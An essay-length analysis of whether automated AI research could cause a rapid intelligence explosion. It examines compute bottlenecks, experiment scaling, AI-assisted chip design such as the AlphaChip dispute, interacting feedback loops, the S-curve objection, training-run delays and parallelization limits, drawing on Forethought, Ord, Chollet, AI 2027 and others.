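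A larger workforce could also choose its experiments better. It could spend months of thought on the design of each test, stop unpromising runs early and remove waste from the code. Factory data are little help here because they record the number of workers but not their skill. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the gains from better choices are limited. If nine out of ten experiments now teach researchers nothing, even perfect choices would make research only ten times as productive.

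Learning about large models from small ones could help for longer. If researchers can predict the result of a full training run from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full run. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and point out that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it stays fixed. The reply works only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolation, from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth and so on, so that they can run more and more useful tests on the same chips.

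Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small models, and they cite two studies of how performance improves with scale. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan used small models to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. But in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the recommended division was wrong and that companies should increase both in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two approaches are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and that the difference appears only in larger runs. By 2023 the older approach would have wasted almost three-quarters of the computing in a typical large run.

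Later researchers blamed the error partly on the small size of the models, but also found that Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of the count and had used the same warm-up period for models of every size. More careful researchers could have avoided both mistakes without more chips. The episode is evidence both that small experiments can mislead researchers and that better analysis can get more out of them.

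Finally, some ways of improving AI, such as writing better software around a finished model, hardly need large experiments. In the formula, though, every route to better AI requires compute. Forethought replies that AI researchers need only one route that works, and that they would choose the one that best uses abundant labour.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, a hundred times as much labour still makes research six times as fast, so the shortage of chips would matter mainly in the later stages. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 within a year. That would be more than ten years of progress if efficiency normally triples each year, so a smaller jump could still count as a fast takeoff, and it would be more likely. The guess about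 σ is based on thinking through what abundant labour could do and on conversations with AI researchers. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up research less than tenfold, but a sceptic could disagree.

### Do better algorithms shorten the queue?

People who expect a software explosion often reply that better algorithms will reduce the need for chips. Forethought, for example, argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments, so experiments aren't a fixed input.

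Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much as its main training run. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from test models no more capable than before, each experiment takes half as much computing power, and the company can run 200.

But perhaps the test models have to become more capable as the main model does. If the company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable main model on the same chips, each experiment still takes 1% of the main run's compute, and the company can still run only 100. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second estimate, and Chan and colleagues repeat it. The reply therefore fails unless its supporters can also show that useful experiments don't have to grow with the main training runs.

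Forethought offers evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on experiments close to the scale of the largest training runs. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

A company could also stop making its main model more capable for a few months and use every improvement to reduce the compute that model needs. Its experiments would then need less compute too, and its chips could run more AI researchers. The company would fall behind on capability, but it would have a much larger workforce when it resumed improving it. This works only if discoveries about the present model also apply to its more capable successor.

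Whitfill has worked out what happens if experiments need less compute as software improves, treating progress in the efficiency of AI researchers separately from progress in the efficiency of experiments. An explosion requires high enough returns to research in only one of the two if labour and experiments are substitutes, but generally in both if they are complements, because the slower one then holds back the other. If returns are high enough in both, the explosion happens however substitutable labour and experiments are. A sceptic who proved that they are complements would therefore still need separate evidence that the efficiency of experiments can't improve fast enough.

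### Gains that appear only in large training runs

In using evidence from the past decade, Forethought assumes that the measured progress came from research. Gundlach and colleagues, a team mostly from MIT FutureTech, give a reason to think that much of it depended on larger training runs. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

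The researchers first took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the inventions they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts raises the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

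Comparing models of different sizes revealed much of the missing progress. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. To match a small transformer at a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing. At a higher level of accuracy, it needed 29 times as much. If that trend continues to the size of training runs in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings of efficiency. More than 10 of the doublings (88%) come from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose advantage grows with scale.

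The exact share is uncertain. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the trend line extends far beyond their experiments. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

This result suggests that past progress is a poor guide to progress on a fixed number of chips, which is also a problem for estimates of r. It weakens Forethought's argument from the past decade, because larger training runs could have kept measured progress steady while experiments close to the largest scale became scarcer. It doesn't measure how many experiments research needs, though sceptics could easily cite it as if it did. A company whose number of chips stopped growing would also keep the gains it already had.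 It could still train very large models, so a new method that works only at that scale would help it at once, provided its researchers could find one.

Finding such an invention could take large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention might look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test and prove valuable only in a large run. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of this than the transformer, which was far ahead of the LSTM even in small tests. Comparing two sizes was enough to show that its lead was growing. The 88% figure itself relies on extrapolating from tiny models to a run many times larger. Unless that method is unreliable, in which case the figure is too, automated researchers could use it to look for the next transformer.

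Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs but suggest that this may be because of the methods researchers chose to look for. AI companies expected to have much more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work better in larger runs. Companies that expected no more chips might have looked for methods that make the best use of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could still make rapid progress, but they would have to work on different problems.

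Some evidence supports this explanation. Epoch AI observes that a shortage of chips pushes companies to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing, and cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as examples of the results. One is GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero by scoring groups of attempts. Epoch AI adds that companies with more chips also have an advantage, because they can test whether a new algorithm still works at large scale.

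The NanoGPT speedrun is a more direct example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the training efficiency of small models improved less than 100-fold in 11 years. The speedrun's contestants sped up the training of one small model more than 20-fold in two years. They could borrow ideas others had already developed, and some of their gains came from faster code or from tricks that suit only this contest. Even so, progress on small models was much faster when people aimed for it. Muon also shows that a search on a few chips can produce methods that are useful for training on many chips.

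### Experiments on research itself

An AI company could measure σ much better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, so they propose using AI agents instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

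The managers' answers would probably not narrow down σ much, because doubling labour has a similar effect across a wide range of values. With equal weights, it raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could estimate the effect that precisely. A hundred times the labour would raise output twofold in the first case and thirtyfold in the second, which would be hard to confuse. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can run a hundred times as many agents, so the test with AI labour would be more informative as well as cheaper.

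The company would also need a group with more agents and proportionally more chips. If a hundred agents achieved little more than one, they might lack chips, or they might be repeating each other's work. Agents with enough chips would still repeat each other's work, so comparing the two groups would show how much the chip shortage matters.

A further trial could test whether useful experiments have to grow with the main training run. Three groups of agents would get the same total computing power, but their tests would be limited to 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the size of the main run. The company would then try each group's best ideas in a much larger run. If the ideas from the smallest tests worked as well as the others, researchers could run a hundred times as many useful experiments on the same chips as they could at the 1% limit. If those ideas kept failing at large scale, more efficient algorithms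 would do little to reduce the wait for chips, and a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting.

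## Chip design by AI, and the reply that factories are slow to build

Better chips would shorten the wait for experiments, and AI already helps design them. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes AlphaChip, a system that arranges components on Google's AI chips, the TPUs. The company wrote in 2024 that chips had fuelled progress in AI and that AlphaChip "returns the favor". Two of its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, later founded the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, whose name refers to recursive self-improvement. Goldie told the trade publication Converge Digest that "closing the loop between AI and hardware" would speed up progress towards superintelligence.

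The usual reply is that nobody can speed up the building of factories, power supplies and machine tools, however good the chip designer is. Both sides have a point about hardware, but designing better chips and making more of them are separate loops with different delays. Neither argument has much bearing on the software loop.

### From specification to data centre

Engineers begin with a chip's architecture, deciding what processing units and memory it needs and how data will move between them. They then describe the circuits in code and check that the logic is right. In physical design, they decide where each component goes on the chip and how wires will connect the components. They send the finished design to the factory, a step called taping out. The factory manufactures the chips, and companies install them in data centres.

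AlphaChip works on one step of physical design. A section of a chip contains large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and up to millions of much smaller components. AlphaChip places only the macros, and other software places the rest and routes the wires. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini said that AlphaChip targeted "a part of physical design" and that chip design has many more stages.

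The table's layout figures come from Google DeepMind and its manufacturing figures from Forethought. The figure for the whole design comes from *RSI 的新闭环* ("The new closed loop of RSI"), an October 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Whole design, from architecture to finished layout | 18 to 24 months |
| Layout alone | Weeks or months for people, hours for AlphaChip |
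| Adapting existing factories and making the new chips in quantity | Many months |
| Building a new factory | Years |

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including two for placement, the step that AlphaChip does, and another 12 to manufacture and install. Instant placement would cut the total from 36 months to 34, while instant design of the whole chip would cut it to 12. Companies also work on several generations of chips at once, so a shorter design time doesn't necessarily mean that new chips come out more often. Google taped out three successive TPU designs with AlphaChip layouts about 13 months apart.

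Mirhoseini emphasises that a much shorter design time would also let engineers design chips and models to suit each other. At present, AI methods change faster than engineers can design chips for them, so engineers have to guess what models will need years later.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip treats placement as a game. It starts with an empty grid, puts down one macro at a time, and earns a higher reward for a layout with shorter wires and less crowding. Its creators reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human designers in power consumption, performance and area.

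Markov (2024) objected in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the six hours didn't include AlphaChip's earlier training on 20 other blocks. Google had also reported results for only five blocks, all from its own unpublished chip designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Two other research groups had found that AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that tries many small changes to a layout and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck.

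Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the group at the University of California, San Diego, that ran the main test had not used their method properly. They said the group had not pre-trained AlphaChip, and compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. They also said the group had stopped training too early, used far less computing power and tested older types of chip. They added that in a blind comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. They say licensing agreements forbid a public comparison.

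Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and co-wrote one of the two critical evaluations. Markov also repeated allegations of misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the performance claims, then published an addendum in September 2024 and removed its warning from the paper.

The San Diego group has since repeated its test to answer the technical objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) started from the version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained, used about ten times as many processes to gather experience as before, trained for longer and included more modern chip technology. They tested three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the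 nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in six.

A commercial tool from Cadence produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine cases. It never took more than two hours, while AlphaChip took between 36 and 113. Human experts finished each design in under 12 hours and beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the two larger designs. (Kahng also helped to create RePlAce, one of the programs that the *Nature* paper reported beating.)

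The public tests therefore favour the critics, but Google's use of AlphaChip is evidence that its layouts can be good enough for real chips. Google used 10 of them in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. According to Goldie, each block's engineers chose AlphaChip's layout over their own only if it was better on every measure. This standard is demanding, but it also means that the finished chips contain only AlphaChip's successes. AlphaChip may also do better on TPUs because it was trained on earlier ones. Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

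The dispute matters less for the pace of AI than its bitterness suggests. In all nine of Cheng and colleagues' cases, the circuit's estimated power use with AlphaChip's placement was within 8% of the estimate for the human placement. Whoever is right, choosing one good placement method over another probably doesn't make a chip several times better.

### AI chip design in 2026

AI now works on much more of a chip's design. The Huxiu article reports that AI is cutting design time from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom taped out an AI chip called Jalapeño in about nine months, though it is unclear how much AI sped up the work. Google's AlphaEvolve has also helped simplify circuits.

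In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and checked an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification. Redwood currently runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another design. The FPGA version is good evidence that the logic works, but it can't show how fast or efficient a manufactured Redwood would be.

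*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, another processor designed by AI. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in order. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, it did 3.83 times as much. Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, so even a manufactured version that was just as efficient wouldn't necessarily make AI cheaper to train.

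Ricursive wants to automate the whole chip design process and cut it from years to weeks. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company had raised $335 million by January 2026, at a $4 billion valuation and with fewer than ten employees. It has also trained its own language model for its design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that a general-purpose version scores 80.5 on TerminalBench, a test of coding agents. The valuation is evidence of what investors expect, and the score is evidence of how well the model programs, but neither shows how good Ricursive's chips will be.

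Data may be an obstacle too, because chip companies keep most real designs secret. Goldie says that Ricursive will not train its models on customers' designs and will rely mainly on synthetic ones. Design software can check much of a synthetic design and estimate its timing and power consumption, but the decisive test comes only after the chip is manufactured.

If the new systems succeed, they would form a more complete loop than AlphaChip did. AlphaChip got better at placement by training on more blocks, not by running on better TPUs. Better TPUs helped Google train Gemini, but Gemini didn't do the placement. A language model such as Ricursive's could design a better chip that is then used to train its successor.

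### Better designs and more chips

Existing factories can often start making a new chip design without delay, so the chip technology loop doesn't have to wait for new factories. But a new design improves only the chips that factories make from then on, whereas better software can improve every chip already in use.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year. For every unit at the start of a year, there are 3.3 at the end, so chips made that year provide 2.3 of the 3.3, or about 70%. If factories switched at the start of the year to a design twice as good as the one they would otherwise have made, the new chips would provide 4.6 units instead of 2.3. The total would then be 5.6 units, about 70% more than without the new design.

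The gain would be 26% after three months, 45% after six months and 91% after two years. If new software let every chip do twice as much, the gain would be 100% as soon as companies installed it. A design only 8% better would add less than 6% after a year, about as much as the stock normally grows in two and a half weeks.

Forethought thinks each hardware loop is more likely than the software loop to keep accelerating by itself. It puts the probability at about 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production and 50% for software, and calls these numbers very rough.

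The estimate for chip technology is based on past progress, when each doubling of the resources for hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Those resources include laboratories and equipment, so the return would be lower if only the amount of thinking doubled. Even so, Forethought expects each doubling of research effort to produce more than one doubling of computing per dollar, which is the condition for acceleration.

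The argument for chip production is that robots could build everything the loop needs, including more robots. Twice as many robots could then build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would make the loop accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. AlphaChip provides little evidence about either estimate, because each assumes that AI has taken over all the work in its loop.

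### How both arguments miss the software loop

The reply that factories are slow to build is a good answer to the claim that robots will multiply the world's supply of chips within a year. It is weaker against predictions of better chip designs, since existing factories can make them. It is irrelevant to predictions of better software on existing chips, unless research needs ever more chips for experiments.

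A long construction time doesn't necessarily mean slow growth either. The stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year even though a factory takes years to build, because companies began building today's factories years ago and the chips keep improving. Slow construction mainly prevents a sudden response to unexpected demand. If AI made chips far more valuable next month, factories started in response would open too late to affect a takeoff lasting less than a year.

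People make the opposite mistake when they cite AI chip design as evidence of a software explosion. AlphaChip can place macros, but it can't choose an experiment or invent a training method. Even a very successful AI chip designer would not raise r, the returns to software research on a fixed stock of chips.

Redwood is somewhat more relevant because designing and checking its circuits is similar to programming. But a working chip is only weak evidence that AI can do the rest of a researcher's job.

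### Loops that are stronger together

Judging each loop separately can make an explosion look less likely than it is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up research in the others. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps getting faster, if the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

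Two weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making software 1% better raises the rate of new software improvements by 0.7% and the rate of new chip improvements by 0.4%. Making chips 1% better raises the rate by 0.7% for chips and 0.4% for software. If only software improves, its growth rate falls by about 19% each time its quality doubles, because 0.7% is less than 1%. The same is true of chips. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of new improvements in each rises by 1.1%, so their growth rates rise by about 7% each time both double in quality.

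Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields. Growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This seriously challenges the view that refuting the software loop refutes an explosion. But six years is much longer than the months many people have in mind, and real growth can't become infinite.

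The simulation also isn't independent support for Forethought's odds. Davidson works at Forethought, and two of his coauthors on the paper, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, did mathematical work used in Forethought's explanation of the odds, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*.

The loops may also run one after another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly multiplies effective computing about a thousandfold and then slows down. The hardware loops start gradually and become extremely fast years later. In another scenario, the software explosion goes much further, and the resulting AI finds ways to adapt and build factories quickly, so progress continues without a noticeable pause.

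The second scenario directly challenges the claim that nobody can speed up factory construction. Forethought notes that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days, so very fast production of computing machinery is at least possible in nature. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and machines that flexible might take longer to make. The example is better evidence of what might eventually be possible than of how fast anyone could build the next chip factory.

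Another connection is Cunningham and colleagues' economic loop, in which AI revenue pays for chips and data that improve AI further, even if AI does no research. Data aside, if a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on new chips, this loop accelerates by itself only if doubling the company's stock of chips more than doubles its revenue. If doubling the stock raises revenue only 1.5-fold, growth from this loop alone slows down, but the extra chips still strengthen the software loop.

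Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly already happening at individual companies, although they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. The reply about factories is most relevant here. One AI company can use its revenue to outbid others for existing chips, but the industry as a whole can't get many more chips than factories make. If production can't keep up with spending, some of the extra money will raise prices instead of adding computing power.

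### Stage, delay and room for improvement

A careful argument for fast takeoff through hardware would name the stage that AI speeds up and add the delays that follow it. Forethought estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, counting both chips and software. Suppose software stopped improving and better chips had to provide a year's growth within six months of the factories switching to them. If the stock of chips kept growing at its usual rate, the new chips would have to be about 11 times as good as the ones they replaced. That would only double the recent pace of growth, and the six months don't include the time needed to design the chips and prepare the factories.

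People who make this argument should also state how much chips can still improve. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current approach to making them, and about a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information in ordinary computing. Production could grow another 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. The 100-fold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, so an AI that doubled the quality of designs every six months would use it up in a little over three years. Anyone forecasting longer growth from better designs would have to assume a new approach to making chips and estimate how long factories would take to adopt it.

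A sceptic has to be equally specific. If new factories take years to build, that limits the number of chips, but the sceptic still has to show that better designs couldn't provide enough extra computing in the meantime. Google could help settle this by having two teams design the same TPU, one with its best AI tools and one without. The difference in design time, and in the manufactured chips' performance per dollar and per watt, would show how much AI contributes to the next generation of hardware.

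## The objection that no growth lasts forever

Chips and algorithms can't improve forever, and some sceptics think this rules out an intelligence explosion. They argue that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, so AI progress will level off too. The classic version of the argument is *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet.

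AI progress will level off at some point, but it can be very fast before then. If AI made ten years' worth of progress in one year and then never improved again, the graph would be an S-curve, and that year would still be a fast takeoff. A sceptic therefore has to show that progress will level off early, or that something limits how fast it can get.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet thinks that self-improving systems are common. For example, better factory robots help make better factory robots, and investors earn returns on their earlier returns. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he agrees that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but he says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. In the 2017 essay he adds diminishing returns and resistance from outside, and concludes that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly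 or along an S-curve.

Chollet's main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he estimates that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but he thinks physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He explains this with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each able to put in the same amount of effort, and pick the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Exponential growth in the number of researchers then only makes up for the growing difficulty, so progress stays linear.

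He also models an AI that does research on itself. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next one but is worth a constant fraction of the one before, so progress eventually falls towards zero. Chollet accepts that progress could be "locally exponential" at the start if enough big discoveries are available. That start could be a fast takeoff. All the discoveries together are worth only twice the first if each is worth half as much as the one before, but 100 times the first if each is worth 1% less. Chollet had no data to choose between such cases, and he told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog."

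The history of science is also a doubtful guide to automated research, where each advance can enlarge the workforce. And whether progress looks linear can depend on how people measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

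Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). One of his counterexamples is the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. This is a good answer to the claim that no real system grows exponentially, but poor evidence for a fast takeoff, since an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

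His thought experiment about bottlenecks is more relevant. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast while their computers ran at the usual speed, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times as fast. This is only a guess, but it shows how a bottleneck could remove 95% of a speedup and still leave enough for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky rejects the inference "bounded, therefore harmless" by pointing out that a supernova is extremely hot even though its temperature is finite.

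### How fast forecasters expect AI to improve

Most current forecasts already assume that growth will end. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) draws AI progress as a curve that ends in a plateau. It reports estimates that automating software research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and calls them very speculative.

Some of the highest speeds come from AI 2027, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much faster AI research would go at each milestone than with human researchers alone. The table also includes the figure for superhuman coders, which the critical post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists with the others.

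| Milestone | Speed of progress | Time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 35 hours |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 times | A little over 4 hours |

To date the milestones, the forecasters guessed how long people would need to go from each one to the next without AI help or more chips. They guessed 19 years for the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, which would take about nine months at 25 times the human speed. Because research keeps speeding up along the way, their median dates for the two milestones are only four months apart, in July and November 2027. These dates are very uncertain, since the 80% interval for the 19-year guess runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

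These speeds are extreme but finite, so pointing out that exponentials end doesn't refute them. Amdahl's law, the rule that limited AlphaEvolve's saving, is a better objection. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, the work that AI can't speed up must take less than 1/2,000 of the original time in total, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The revision came before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

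Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a smaller jump. They think a software explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but would be somewhat unlikely to fit in more than ten. Their model limits how efficient software can become, and they estimated that limit partly by interviewing people about possible improvements. Davidson later agreed in a comment that the limit is much more uncertain than their simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would presumably also make explosions that end early more likely.

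Other forecasters doubt that even a moderate speedup will come soon. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, gave it 8%. Both groups were forecasting a tripled pace, which doesn't require growth to last forever.

A sceptic could still use the S-curve by showing that the upper limit is close. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach long before the limits of intelligence itself, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. But even a fairly low limit allows a fast takeoff. If software can become only 1,000 times as efficient as it is now, its efficiency could still grow for more than six years at the recent rate of tripling each year.

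### What growth to infinity would require

Some equations that economists use to model AI research produce infinite growth in finite time. In August 2026, Ord showed that this is much harder to achieve when the model includes feedback that comes in steps. Growth then reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation time, which is the time per trip around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

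If each trip doubles the quality of AI software and takes three months, quality rises 16-fold a year for as long as the pattern continues. Now suppose that the first trip takes three months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times are 3 months, 2.25 months, about 1.7 months and so on, and they add up to 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the first year. But the 60th trip would have to take about a third of a second, and nobody could train and test a new AI system in that time.

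A more realistic version has a minimum generation time. If no trip can take less than a month, the first four trips take 8.2 months and each later one takes a month. Software would be 128 times as good after a little over 11 months, and would then improve about 4,000-fold a year. It would never become infinitely good, but progress would then be about seven and a half times as fast as at the recent rate.

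Progress can keep accelerating even when the generation time doesn't shrink. If every generation takes three months and the successive gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, software becomes 32,768 times as good in the first year. The doubling time falls towards zero, but quality is still finite on any given date. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite growth under realistic conditions, but not a fast takeoff.

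Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly go through several phases. At first it grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, and becomes steady again at a much higher rate once the generation time can't get shorter. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches an upper limit. In this account, the S-curve that sceptics expect includes an intelligence explosion in the middle.

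### Waiting for training runs

Training runs are a more serious obstacle, because they limit how fast AI can improve as well as how far. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. In their worked example of full automation, software quality is doubling in less than three months within a year, and about every two weeks once progress reaches ten times its initial pace. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month run, each model would have to be about 100 times as good as the one before to keep up that two-week pace.

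The delay also limits how quickly the loop can gain strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models improvements that speed up research only after a full development cycle. If each extra gain leads to another 1.5 times as large one cycle later, and a cycle takes three months, the extra gains take at least five months to double, however much research a company does. To make them double sooner, the company has to shorten the cycle or get more from each improvement.

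The usual reply is that a company can keep improving a model after its main training run, through shorter rounds of further training or better software around the model. It is unclear how much improvement this allows. Ord notes that an agent could redesign its own surrounding software in seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

A company can also use more efficient training methods to shorten its runs. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in about three weeks instead of three months. But it gives up the more capable model it could have trained in the full three months. It could also compromise with a six-week run that has twice the effective compute of the original run.

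Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that such workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop. Both also co-wrote the more cautious paper by Chan and colleagues, which says that direct evidence on the question is lacking. For now, the length of training runs is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which AI makes a year's progress every few hours. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of three years' progress in one year, since a company could complete four runs in that time and improve the model between them.

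### Research that has to happen in order

Having more AI researchers may not help when each step depends on the result of the last. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then use the results to look for more. Standard growth models omit this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

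AI research faces the same limit in its experiments, because many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes just as long. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise argues that friction grows as the number of agents increases.

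Companies can get better at dividing up research, for example by organising AI agents into teams. Trammell calls the methods and tools for doing this "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard conclusions about an explosion still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In this model, returns to research effort above 1 are therefore not enough to predict an explosion. Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves.

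Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently. If so, a million AI researchers might achieve much less than their number implies, but a company could get further by making each one better.

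AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their experiment logs. But Trammell considers today's copies too similar. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better training could make AI researchers more varied. To find the group size at which extra agents stop helping, he proposes giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could also see whether better coordination tools raise that size.

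### Reading a date off a formula

Supporters of fast takeoff make the opposite mistake when they treat the point at which a formula reaches infinity as a forecast. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind this growth. The first doubling still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, after which computers would be infinitely fast. The calculation is correct, but chip companies can't design and manufacture a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time.

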